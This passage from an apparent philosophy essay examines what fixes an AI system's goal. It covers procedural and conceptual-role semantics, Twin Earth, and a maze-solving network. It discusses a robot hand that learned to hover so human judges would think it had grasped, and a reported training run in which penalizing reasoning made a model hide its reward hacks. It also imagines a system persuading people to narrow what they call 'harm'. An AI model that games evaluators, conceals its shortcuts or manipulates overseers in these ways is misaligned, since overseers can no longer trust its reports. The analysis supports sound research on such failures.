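2. It turned "red block" into a search through its list of objects for anything with the entries *block* and *red*. The word "the" added a requirement that the search should find a single object, or one that the conversation had already singled out. Otherwise SHRDLU could ask which block the user meant.
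3. It turned "pick up" into a routine with a gap for the object, and filled the gap with the result of the search.
4. It ran the routine, which had conditions of its own. If the arm was holding something else, it had to put that down. If another block was on top of the red one, it had to find a free space and move the other block there.
5. It moved the arm to the red block, gripped it, recorded that the arm was now holding it, and replied "OK".

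In Winograd's best-known sample conversation, SHRDLU moved a green block off a red one before picking the red one up, though the user hadn't mentioned the green block. The procedural account is appealing partly because the same structure explains both what the command means and how a system can carry it out in circumstances the user didn't mention.

Suppes applied the idea to single words. He took the meaning of "red" to be the procedure a person uses to apply the word in a given context, so the procedure may differ between a paint shop and a dark street. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird applied the idea to the mind, comparing how a person understands a sentence to how a computer handles a program, as Fowler recounts in *Mental models and meaning*. A person who hears "Shut that door" first compiles the words into a mental program and then may execute it by shutting the door.

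### Fodor's objection

In *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978), Jerry Fodor argued that compiling a sentence doesn't explain what it means, because a compiler translates one set of symbols into another. SHRDLU's test for "red" looked for the entry *red* beside an object's name, and Winograd had put that entry there. The program would run the same if *red* were replaced everywhere with *green* or *salty*. Fodor also compared a program that simulates the Six-Day War with one that plays chess. In principle, both could compile into the same machine instructions, and nothing in those instructions would determine which of the two the computer was doing.

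One response is to connect the procedures to perception, so that the test for "red" uses a camera. Fodor thought this revived the mistake of verificationism, the view that a claim's meaning is the method of checking it. If "red block" meant whatever passes a visual test, a white block under a red lamp would be a red block. Similarly, if "grasped" meant whatever looks grasped to the camera, the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the object would have grasped it.

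Johnson-Laird replied in the same year that Fodor had invented a straw man. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, thought Johnson-Laird had amply defended this charge. Dennett, a long-standing opponent of Fodor's, complained that Fodor attacked idealised versions of AI research while taking little interest in the actual models. Compiling was indeed only half of Johnson-Laird's theory. The other half was execution, and executing "Shut that door" results in a shut door rather than another symbol.

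But this reply relies on the connection between the procedure and the door, which is what a referential theorist wanted all along. Johnson-Laird's theory moved in that direction. According to Fowler, Johnson-Laird came to think that his early version, which broke words down into basic mental operations, had only related language to itself. In the 1980s he proposed that people use sentences to build mental models, whose parts and relations mirror those of a situation. Procedures construct and check these models, which get their meaning by corresponding to the world. Fowler therefore classifies the later theory as a correspondence theory of meaning, though it lacked a detailed account of how the correspondence works, especially for negation and for situations that don't exist.

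The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes Fodor's alternative, in which concepts are atoms without internal structure and get their content from informational relations to external things. On this view, it is again hard to choose between "coin" and "coin or end wall". *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back*, a later defence of AI research against Fodor, takes a third position, in which meaning lies in how representational structures relate to each other and to the world as a whole.

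Fodor's objection is less damaging for a goal than for a descriptive state. The procedure can determine when a system will stop, or what it will try next, even if nothing determines what its symbols stand for. But the procedure alone cannot get us from "this check returns 1" to "the hand is holding the object".

### Goals as programs

Some recent work in cognitive science comes close to treating a goal as a success test. Guy Davidson and colleagues (2025) modelled the games people invent in a simulated room as programs that produce rewards. A program might give a point for each ball the player throws into a bin from behind a line. Abel and Ho describe these reward programs as one of several possible languages for goals. Unlike the usual reward function, a program can refer to the order of events, so it can distinguish a ball thrown into the bin from one the player carried there.

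Programs of this kind also combine well. If one test passes when the hand is holding a ball and another passes when a nearby glass is still upright, a third can require both. The system then has to plan for the combined test and can't just combine the movements it would make for each test separately. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat that has learned one route past a blue piece of cheese and another past a pink one. If the rat wants both pieces, it shouldn't average the routes, since the average may go past neither.

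The small differences in a program can matter more than the large ones. Suppose the designers give a robot one point for holding a ball and add a bonus for moving towards it, to speed up learning. If the bonus rewards every approach and ignores retreats, the best policy may be to move back and forth forever without touching the ball. Researchers can avoid this by making the bonus a difference. Let Φ(*s*) measure how close the hand is to the ball in situation *s*. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is then

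γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the factor by which the system discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, a robot that backs away and returns loses as much as it gains. According to a theorem that Abel and Ho cite, a bonus of this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and other forms may not. So a program with the bonus and one without it can express the same goal, while a program that lacks only the subtraction can express a different one.

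### Three places to look for the robot's test

The people judging the clips meant to approve of grasping, but from a flat image they could only apply a test something like "the hand seems to have the object". If asked, they would have said that a hand merely in front of an object had not grasped it, so their verdict on the clip was a mistake by their own standard.

The reward model turned those verdicts into numbers. In Christiano and colleagues' method, it receives the agent's observations and actions, whereas the judges see a video. It can therefore learn to reward something that neither the designers nor the judges had in mind, such as a certain position of the arm, as long as this predicts the judges' choices.

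The policy may contain no test. Its network turns observations into movements, and after training it doesn't need the reward model. By contrast, the planning agent PlaNet chooses actions by their predicted reward, and SHRDLU checks its conditions as it goes. If the robot moves its hand to a learned position whenever it detects an object, a strict proceduralist should say that it has a routine but no success test. A more generous one could treat the routine as the goal's content, since content can include procedures for bringing something about as well as tests.

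OpenAI describes the resulting policies as ones that "trick the evaluators". This is a fair description of the effect, but it suggests a goal that concerns evaluators, and the published account gives no evidence of such a goal. Moving the camera would be informative. If the camera moved to the other side of the object and the hand followed it, the policy would be using the line of sight. If the hand stayed where it was, the policy would have learned something like "put the hand a little to the left of the object", which happened to be the right place to fool a fixed camera. (For the first result to be possible, the policy would have to receive information about where the camera was.)

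The procedural account can give a different answer for each part of the system. The designers' test was for grasping, the test the judges could apply was for apparent grasping, and the policy's routine may have concerned only the position of the hand.

### Two tests that agree until the robot improves

Training can reveal a difference between two tests that seemed the same, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the touch test passes a clip if the fingers press on a ball from both sides, and the picture test passes it if the hand covers the ball in the image and the ball doesn't roll away. Early in training, the robot mostly waves its arm about. Of 400 clips, 380 show the hand well away from the ball and 20 show a successful grasp. The tests agree on all 400, so they produce the same comparisons and, with the same random choices in training, the same reward model.

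As the robot improves, it can learn either to reach for the ball and close its fingers, which works 60% of the time because the ball is slippery, or to hold its hand in front of the ball, which looks right 95% of the time.

| Test | 400 early clips | Reaching and closing | Hovering in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch test | passes 20 | passes 60% | passes 0% |
| Picture test | passes the same 20 | passes 60% | passes 95% |
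| Picture test with depth lines | passes the same 20 | passes 60% | passes 10% |

Training on the touch test favours reaching, while training on the picture test favours hovering. The early clips didn't show this difference because the robot did not hover yet. Optimisation led the robot into situations where the two tests would always have given different results, without changing either test.

Collecting more judgements would not have helped by itself, because once the robot starts to hover, the judges see clips of hovering and approve them. Their approval then reinforces the reward model's high score for hovering. The depth lines help because they change the test that people can apply. Even with the lines, the picture test passes a tenth of the hovering clips, so it is not equivalent to the touch test. It only has to be accurate enough to make reaching more rewarding than hovering.

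This suggests that training could have produced real grasping, and OpenAI seems to have achieved it just by giving the judges better evidence. A designer could also have used touch sensors. But if neither the judges nor any sensor could distinguish a grasp from a hover, the training signal would be the same for both. The robot might still learn to grasp if grasping happened to be easier, but not because of the feedback.

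### When are two tests one goal?

Under Suppes's strictest standard, two checks define different goals even if they differ only in whether they test the left or right finger first, but hardly anyone needs to distinguish goals so finely.

Abel and Ho's view of rewards offers a more natural standard, under which two programs mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way, even if their syntax differs. By this standard, the two finger checks express the same goal, but the touch test and the picture test express different goals because they rank hovering and reaching differently.

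The syntax can still matter in practice. Abel and Ho compare the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more, which they regard as similar in meaning. The second may be easier to plan for because a person can start by thinking of a dish instead of listing restaurants to avoid. Their example also shows that similar goals can easily differ in what satisfies them, since someone who skips dinner eats out less without cooking more.

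Whether the touch test and the picture test count as the same goal depends on the range of cases over which their verdicts have to match. If the range covers only the training clips, they are one goal, but the robot's later behaviour contradicts this. If it covers every conceivable situation, nobody could ever confirm that two tests are the same. A more useful range is the set of situations that the system could bring about if it became much better at passing either test. By this standard, the answer depends on the system's abilities. The tests may be equivalent for a robot that can't put its hand between the camera and the ball, but they would stop being equivalent if engineers gave it a longer arm.

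This is inconvenient for anyone who wants content to be a fixed property of the test. But it is useful to a designer, who can look for trouble in the behaviour that a more capable version of the system could discover, rather than in the clips on which the current version already agrees with the judges.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

A similar problem can arise when the evidence is a language model's own writing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) sets out Google's approach to safety for a new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that Google examined and that wasn't part of any production model. The run penalized reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend,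 and the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

The model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but features of its solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model's discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often.

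If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of hacks, a rough calculation gives about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. So the model still mentioned most of its hacks, and the 61% drop in hacking vocabulary greatly overstates how far the mentioned hacks declined.

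Google wanted the penalty to test whether a model took shortcuts, but it also responded to whether the model wrote about them. A model that stops taking shortcuts passes on both counts, and so does an honest model that never had any to discuss. But a model can reduce the penalty more easily by not mentioning its shortcuts, much as the robot hand could look as if it was grasping by hovering without gripping. Leaving the written reasoning out of the penalty would keep that reasoning more useful as evidence, because training would then not reward the model for hiding its shortcuts there.

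We can't tell from the figures what test, if any, the model applied, because silent hacks could have arisen in two ways. The model may have learned to avoid certain words without representing the penalty or anybody who might read them. Or it may have represented that a reader would object to the shortcut, and not mentioned it for that reason.

### Knowing that the test has failed

The procedural account works best for systems that have no information beyond their test. It explains why the hand stays in front of the object and identifies which changes would make a difference, and it led naturally to a repair. It does this without assuming that the robot intends to deceive, and without needing a theory of how the robot's states refer to objects.

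The procedural account works less well for a system that has reason to distrust its test. Suppose somebody on a diet steps on the bathroom scales, sees the number they were hoping for, and then notices that the scales read three kilograms low. They don't conclude that they have reached their goal, because the number was only evidence of it. Similarly, a robot's camera check could indicate a grasp when the robot also has information that its hand is in front of the ball and its fingers are touching nothing. If it then tries again, it seems to have had the goal of grasping and to have recognised that the check was wrong.

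A proceduralist can reply that this robot has a longer test, which uses its fingers as well as its camera. That is plausible for one extra check, but the touch sensors can fail too. A robot could have information that they sometimes fail but no better sensor to consult. It might then be unsure whether it had grasped the ball even though every test it could run had passed. This difficulty is more acute in the diamond maximiser, a thought experiment about a system that values a substance it never observes directly.

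The opposite case is just as difficult for a proceduralist. Suppose a robot has the same information, recognises that it isn't holding the ball, and keeps hovering because the judges will approve. It could move exactly like a robot that has only learned where to put its hand, but only the first would respond to news that the judges had got a second camera. A proceduralist can include that response in the procedure, but then the procedure has to cover what the robot takes to be true about hands, balls, cameras and judges, and how it uses this to decide what to do. The goal's content then no longer comes from a test, and the account has effectively become a conceptual-role account.

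## Twin Earth: the goal as a place in a system of beliefs and desires

If a goal's content depends only on what a system takes to be true and how it uses that to decide, two systems that are exactly alike inside should have the same goal. In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a case that suggests they might not.

### Two planets and two simulators

Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, that duplicates Earth in almost every detail. As *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* retells the story, many people on Earth have atom-for-atom duplicates there, with the same experiences and a language they also call "English". But the liquid in their lakes and taps is XYZ, a different chemical that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. (We have to ignore the fact that human bodies are mostly water.) Putnam concluded that a thirsty person on Earth who asks for "water" is asking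 for H₂O, while her duplicate is asking for XYZ, although nothing in their heads differs. Ordinary judgements are less clear-cut. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people tend to think the Twin Earth liquid is water in one sense and not in another.

Engineers could set up something similar by making two copies of one untrained network and training each to keep a garden's tank full of liquid from a lake. One copy, the water agent, trains in a simulator where the lake contains water. The other, the XYZ agent, trains in a simulator where it contains XYZ. The simulated liquids differ only in that XYZ dissolves copper above 60°C, and nothing in training gets hotter than 40°C, so both networks receive the same images and rewards. If training also uses the same random numbers, they end up with identical weights, like the two teams' CoinRun networks.

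*Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* sets out conditions for a case like this. The two liquids must be distinct kinds of substance, which the copper ensures. The subjects must have no views about chemistry, and these agents have none. The word, or here the goal representation, must also aim at a kind of substance, and it is much less certain that the agents' representation does. If it covers anything clear that flows, water and XYZ both satisfy it, and the two agents have the same goal on any account. Whether it aims at a substance or an appearance seems to depend on how the agent uses it.

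### What a conceptual role includes

*Inferentialism, Australian-Style* traces the idea that use gives a representation its content to the work of Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s. Gilbert Harman later gave an influential version, included in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. Harman holds that words get their meanings from thoughts, thoughts get their contents from concepts, and concepts get theirs from their role in perception, inference and the practical reasoning that leads to action.

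Most concepts have more than one kind of role. We apply the concept *green* mainly by looking, but we also infer that a green fruit may be unripe and that an object that is red in one place isn't also green there. We use the concept *because* mainly in inference, since people often infer whatever would best explain what they have observed. A concept is a concept of danger partly because of how it affects what a person does next.

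Harman assigns roles to concepts rather than to whole thoughts. The belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola has clear content but no regular use in anyone's thinking, so its content must come from concepts that are used in other thoughts. The same reasoning explains how a system could adopt a goal it has never had before. If someone asks the garden robot to fill the tank with lemonade, the robot can have a goal about lemonade as long as the concept of lemonade already has a role in its other states.

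Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, argues that roles explain behaviour that reference leaves unexplained. When Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", both thoughts are about the same man. But only the first is sure to make him jump aside, because he could think the second while believing he is Napoleon. Conversely, if Block and his Twin Earth duplicate notice that their trousers are on fire, both jump into the nearest swimming pool, and the same reasoning explains both jumps even though their words for the liquid refer to different substances.

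He also imagines a tour bus carrying equal numbers of people from the two planets, with no relevant differences in their genes or in anything that has ever affected their senses. If psychologists treated preferring to drink water and preferring to drink XYZ as different mental states, they would have to attribute much of the variation among the passengers to something with no effect on anybody's body. Block concludes that psychology needs a way of classifying thoughts that ignores this difference. Anyone comparing the weights of the water agent and the XYZ agent would be in the same position as those psychologists.

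A conceptual role leaves out many of a state's causes and effects. Block compares it with the culinary role of herring, which includes whatever affects human dining but not the amusement that herring may give to penguins. Conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that matter to inference, decision and the like. For example, suppose a system contains an internal sentence in which some symbol joins "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal". The symbol means "if … then" if the sentence interacts with others in the right way:

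- With "Felix is a cat", it tends to produce "Felix is an animal".
- With "Felix is not an animal", it tends to produce "Felix is not a cat".
- With the question whether Felix is an animal, it tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

### From probabilities to goals

In 1977 Hartry Field proposed a precise definition, which Block reports. Two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for a person if

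P(A given C) = P(B given C) for every sentence C.

The definition is very demanding, because two sentences A and B share a role for a person only if the person is certain that they are true or false together. Suppose somebody thinks there is even a small chance that A is true and B is false, and let C be "A and not B". Given C, A has probability 1 and B has probability 0, so their roles differ. "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates" therefore have different roles for anybody who isn't sure that Cicero was Tully.

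The definition is also an idealisation. Thirty pieces of evidence, each present or absent, give 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and Harman pointed out that nobody could keep track of so many conditional probabilities. Block adds that the definition covers only changes in the probability of existing hypotheses, whereas real reasoning sometimes produces new ones.

Field's definition concerns belief, but a goal also needs a role in choice. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a common principle connecting belief and choice, which says that, roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. To add this to the definition, let V(C), the desirability of C, be the average value of the ways C could be true, weighted by their probabilities. A goal's role then includes the probability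 that it is satisfied given each C and the desirability of each C. This covers means-end reasoning, since C can be one of the system's own actions and the system takes the action with the highest V. Two systems have the same goal if these numbers match for every C, apart from the choice of units.

A garden robot can pump liquid into its tank from a nearby well, which nearly always contains the same liquid as the lake. A sensor can report that a sample is a different substance from the lake's. The robot's goal might be a tank of lake liquid or a tank of any clear liquid. Using invented numbers, success is worth 10 and failure 0.

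| Situation | Probability of lake liquid | Probability of clear liquid | Desirability if the goal is lake liquid | Desirability if the goal is clear liquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pump stays off | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The pump runs | 0.90 | 0.91 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| The pump runs and the sensor reports a different substance | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The robot can also empty the tank and refill it from the lake. This has an 80% chance of success and a penalty of 1, so its desirability is 7.0 for either goal. If the sensor sends no report, the robot runs the pump and then leaves the tank alone, whichever goal it has. After a report, leaving the tank alone has a desirability of only 0.5 for a robot with the lake-liquid goal, so it empties and refills the tank. For a robot with the clear-liquid goal, leaving the tank alone has a desirability of 9.5, so it does nothing.

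If training never includes such a report, it rewards the two goals almost equally. The robot's goal still has one role or the other (or something in between), because a state's conceptual role includes what it would do in circumstances that have not arisen. Designers who want the first goal can add such reports to training and reward the robot only for lake liquid.

But no training of this kind distinguishes the water agent from the XYZ agent, because their numbers are the same in every row, although "lake liquid" is water for one and XYZ for the other.

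### Inside the skin and outside it

On a short-arm theory, conceptual roles stop at the sense organs and muscles, so the water agent and the XYZ agent have the same goal. On Harman's long-arm theory, roles extend to the objects that a system perceives and acts on, so their goals differ. Block prefers a two-factor theory, in which content has an internal part, the short-arm role, and an external part that a theory of reference describes. He compares this with the word "I". Everyone uses it by the same rule, that it refers to the speaker, so it refers to different people when different people say it. Similarly, the two agents share a rule that picks out water in one simulator and XYZ in the other.

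Block doubts that Harman's theory is really an alternative. Suppose an astronaut from Earth lands in a sea of XYZ and radios home that she is surrounded by water. At that moment her word "water" is connected with XYZ, which seems to make her message true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, and explains this by saying that her word's role involves the substance she normally refers to. Similarly, he says that when people can't tell elms from beeches, the role of their word "elm" includes its role in the minds of experts who can. Block suspects that Harman is building a theory of reference into his roles. If we remove everything outside the body from these roles, short-arm roles remain, and the part we removed looks much like Block's external factor.

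Suppose the engineers install the XYZ agent in a real garden, beside a lake of water. The agent fills the tank and the plants thrive. On a short-arm theory, nothing has gone wrong. On Harman's theory, the agent is like the astronaut, so its goal is unsatisfied, although nothing in the agent or the garden shows this. After some years beside the lake, water may become the substance the agent normally deals with, and its goal would then have changed without any change in its weights.

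The example has a practical parallel, because engineers often train robots in simulators, which contain no water, only code that calculates how water would look and move. If the training environment alone determined reference, a robot trained in a simulator would have a goal about something in the code, and no real lake could satisfy it. A two-factor theorist can avoid this result by holding that where people use the robot helps fix what its goal refers to. On this view, training sets the internal factor, and the designers set the external one by choosing where to use the robot.

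Training may also influence reference indirectly. Block argues that a word's internal role determines which theory of reference is correct, though not what the word refers to. He uses an example from Saul Kripke. Suppose historians discovered that the man behind the stories about Moses was an Egyptian fig merchant who had made them all up. We would conclude that Moses didn't do those things, not that he never existed. This disposition makes "Moses" refer through a causal chain rather than a description. Similarly, the robot that empties its tank after the sensor's report treats its goal as being about a kind of substance, while the robot that does nothing treats it as being about an appearance. Designers can train that difference, even if they can't train a network to aim at water when its world contains only XYZ.

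This also bears on an objection by Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who asked what connects the two factors. They wondered why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but be true only if 3 is a prime number. In his later encyclopedia article, Block replies that anyone who accepts both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they regard the two as factors of meaning. His earlier argument about Moses suggests a better reply, that the role restricts what the referent can be. For example, a state that leads a robot to test liquids and empty tanks is unlikely to be about prime numbers.

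### If every inference counts

Fodor and Lepore's main objection is that conceptual-role semantics leads to holism, the view that the meaning of any expression depends on its connections with all the others. If you infer that an animal is dangerous because it is a tiger, and your friend doesn't, then on this view you mean different things by "tiger". Since no two people make all the same inferences, no two people would share any concepts. The garden robot couldn't share a goal with its designers, or even keep the same goal after learning that the lake freezes in January.

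One reply is to count only some connections. The traditional candidates are inferences that hold by definition, such as from "bachelor" to "male". But W. V. Quine persuaded many philosophers that no principled line separates these from ordinary well-supported beliefs, and Block adds that the definitional inferences would give "cat" and "dog" the same role. Christopher Peacocke preferred to count the inferences that a thinker finds immediately compelling, and Paul Horwich preferred to count the regularities of use that explain the other regularities.

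Horwich's proposal suits goals best. Suppose the robot has a basic disposition to accept a liquid only if it is the same substance as the lake's. This could explain why it empties the tank after a report, ignores harmless dye and refuses solvents. The fact that the lake freezes in January would then affect how the robot pursues its goal but not what the goal is. To confirm this, engineers would have to find out which of the robot's dispositions produce the others, and no list of its behaviour would be enough to show that.

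Fodor and Lepore also object that roles don't combine the way meanings do. In an example that Block discusses, somebody thinks that rattling snakes are especially dangerous, for reasons unrelated to what they infer from "rattling" or "snake" alone. A theorist who counts only privileged inferences can leave the inference to danger out of the meaning. But in practice, designers who check how a system uses "prevent" and how it uses "harm" might still be surprised by what it does to prevent harm.

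Block prefers to give up strict sameness of meaning and speak of degrees of similarity, much as decision theorists replaced plain belief with degrees of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this reply. To measure how similar two people's concepts are, we would count the inferences they share. But two inferences are the same only if they involve the same concepts, so we seem to need shared concepts before we can start counting.

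Even if we could measure similarity, we would have to decide how much is enough. One way is to ask how much the designers would lose by their own standards. This is more useful than counting rows of the table, because the two goals nearly agree in two of the three rows but lead to opposite actions in the other. Suppose the designers want lake liquid and the robot has the clear-liquid goal. Each time the sensor reports a different substance, the robot scores 0.5 when it could have scored 7.0. If this happens once in every 100 runs, the average loss is 0.065 per run, which hardly matters in a garden. But as with the touch test and the picture test, the answer depends on what the robot can do. The rate could rise if the robot learned that it could fill the tank faster with cleaning fluid from the shed.

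The intended goal isn't perfectly precise either. Two designers might disagree about whether muddy lake water counts. We can't reasonably require the robot's goal to match the designers' goals more closely than those goals match each other.

### What a model can learn from text alone

Language models have made these arguments less abstract, because a model trained only on text learns from relations among words. In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that such a model can have meaning without reference, because meaning comes largely from conceptual role and many meaningful terms have no obvious referent. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes this as the view that the models have inferential semantics (how expressions relate to each other) but lack referential semantics (how expressions relate to the world).

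Søgaard argues that language models learn both inferential and referential semantics. His main evidence is that a program can produce a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. A language model represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the arrangement of these points is similar across languages. The program aligns the English points with the German ones, then pairs words that lie close together, such as "dog" and "Hund". According to Søgaard, this would be impossible if the models had learned only inferential semantics.

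The weak step in Søgaard's argument is the claim that English and German language models could not be matched if they had no connection to the world. A dictionary connects words with other words. If English and German speakers make similar inferences about dogs, a conceptual-role theorist would expect the patterns in the two models to match, even if neither model had any connection with dogs. Søgaard also cites stronger evidence from work that matches language models with image models. He calls the result "weak" referential semantics because it connects words with a representation of the world and not with the world itself.

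The dictionaries do, however, help to answer the difficulty about counting shared inferences. The program starts with no shared concepts. It compares whole patterns and then finds the pairs of words, so we can measure similarity of role without a prior translation. Philosophers have objected since the 1920s that a match in structure shows little, because almost any two collections of the same size can be matched under some choice of relations. Søgaard replies that in these models the measure of distance is fixed in advance. Even so, the method would match the water agent's states perfectly with the XYZ agent's and would not reveal which liquid either had trained on.

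Some philosophers hold that only chatbots, which learn from human feedback, can refer. Søgaard objects that a model might already perform so well that fine-tuning on feedback changed none of its weights. The philosophers' view would then imply that copies of the fine-tuned model understand language while identical copies of the original do not, which he finds absurd. This objection is unlikely to persuade Putnam's followers, who already accept a similar result about people on two planets.

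Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the opposite conclusion from Søgaard's. They argue that an utterance's meaning depends on the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the right kind of intentions. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else assumes she means the cricket bat, but what she said is false, because she meant the animal. The necessary intention can be implicit, and may be no more than a link from the right concept to the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even this, partly because the same vector encodes both senses of "bat". The vector that enters the network is the same for both, but later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" differ between a sentence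 about caves and one about cricket.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reply to Piantadosi and Hill is more persuasive. Defenders of conceptual roles often start with "and", which seems to get its meaning from simple rules: from A and B, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer either one. An electrical component can follow the same pattern, by giving a high voltage only when both its inputs are high, without meaning anything by it. The rules describe the meaning of "and" only if A and B already stand for something that can be true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point with an imaginary language, English*, that has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on that text would end up with the same weights as one trained on English.

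This example applies Twin Earth to language models, and a two-factor theorist can reply in the same way. It suggests that statistical patterns in text don't fix reference by themselves, but the two models would still share an internal role. Even if a model's outputs were meaningless, the model could still have goals. If a language model controlled the garden pump, its internal states could steer it towards a full tank whether or not it meant anything by the word "tank".

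### Deferring to people about "harm"

Suppose designers want a language model to avoid harm. They can't list every kind of harm, so they might hope the model will mean what we mean by "harm", just as people who can't recognise an elm still refer to elms by "elm".

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think this sort of deference is easy to achieve. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still a claim about Peano, so she has referred to him even though her only belief about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can refer in the same way, because it acquires its words from people who used them meaningfully.

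Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Kripke's example of somebody who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) try to do without such intentions. Their main example is an imaginary program that calculates credit scores. With different training data, the same starting network could have become a program for predicting people's favourite films, so they use its causal history to explain why its output of 550 is a credit score. For names, they propose that a system can refer to whatever was the dominant source of its training information. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that many people share the name Muhammad. If most of the training text concerned a famous boxer, then on this proposal a system that told another Muhammad his credit score would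 be referring to the boxer. The word "harm" could raise a similar problem, since people use it for injuries, financial losses, insults and damage to property.

The right causal source does not guarantee the right role either. Søgaard imagines two models that train on a text about Benny slamming a door. Both have the same causal links to the text and learn to predict the word "door", but one connects doors with slamming and the other connects them with Benny.

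Patrick Butlin has proposed a more demanding kind of deference, which Søgaard discusses. A system must be disposed to stop applying a concept to something when it learns that experts don't apply it there. This makes deference part of the concept's role, so designers could train a system to defer and test whether it does. A model that met this condition for "harm" could reasonably be said to mean what we mean by the word, even if it often misjudged particular cases.

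Even if a model meant exactly what we mean by "harm", that would not settle how it acts. It could use the concept only to describe things, or to choose its targets. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A state whose content is a complete proposition could still be a directive, a description or a mere supposition.

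Even if the model has the goal of avoiding harm, its deference might affect what it writes but not what it plans. Suppose a model manages pest control for an orchard and receives a report that toxicologists now consider one of its sprays harmful to fish. When asked, it correctly says that the spray is harmful, but it keeps scheduling the spray because its planning still relies on an old estimate. In real networks, too, a change can reach some uses of a piece of information and not others. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it did not supply the name.

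The designers therefore need the model to change its plans when the experts' verdict changes, and to ask or wait when it has no verdict. On a conceptual-role account, these dispositions are part of having the goal of avoiding harm as we understand it, whereas on a purely referential account, a model could have that goal without any of them.

Deference also creates another goal that is easy to confuse with the intended one. "Avoid harm" and "avoid whatever people call harm" lead to the same actions as long as people keep using the word in the same way. But a system could satisfy the second by persuading people to use the word more narrowly. Ordinary corrections reward both goals equally, because each correction is both evidence about harm and an instance of what people call harm. To separate the two goals, designers would have to include training cases in which the system could influence people's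 judgements, and be able to tell when it had.

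## A maze-solving network: finding and changing a goal representation

To find out whether a concept such as "harm" steers a model's plans or only its descriptions, researchers have to examine the model's internal states and what they do. An early study of this kind used a much simpler system, a simulated mouse in a maze. Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agent, had also trained networks to steer the mouse to cheese that was always near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the activations that tracked the cheese in one of these networks and changed them to see where the mouse would go.

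### Cheese or corner

The network has 3.5 million weights and receives a small colour image of the whole maze. It has no memory, so it chooses each move from the current image alone. In training, the mouse started at the bottom left and the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. Reaching the cheese ended the run and earned a reward of 10. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the trained network steered the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others.

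They ran it in about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split at some square. A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or far from the fork, with the distance from the fork measured either in steps or in a straight line. The distance from the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point.

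Straight-line distance is a surprising factor because the mouse can't walk through walls, so the best policy would count only steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse is more likely to pursue the cheese because it looks close in the image. The evidence is fairly weak. When they repeated the analysis on 13 networks, each trained with a corner region of a different size, the effect was absent in three and reversed in one.

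In those other networks, varying the cheese's position more widely during training seems to have brought the learned goal closer to the intended one, but it didn't remove the influence of the corner. Mice trained with the cheese in the corner square, or in the top-right 2 × 2 squares, never pursued it outside the top-right 5 × 5 region. Mice trained with larger regions sometimes did. But even when the training region was 15 × 15, the mouse was more likely to go for cheese nearer the corner.

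### Eleven channels

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. A channel is laid out roughly like the maze, so a number near its top left depends mostly on the top left of the image. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and visually identified 11 channels whose positive values followed it.

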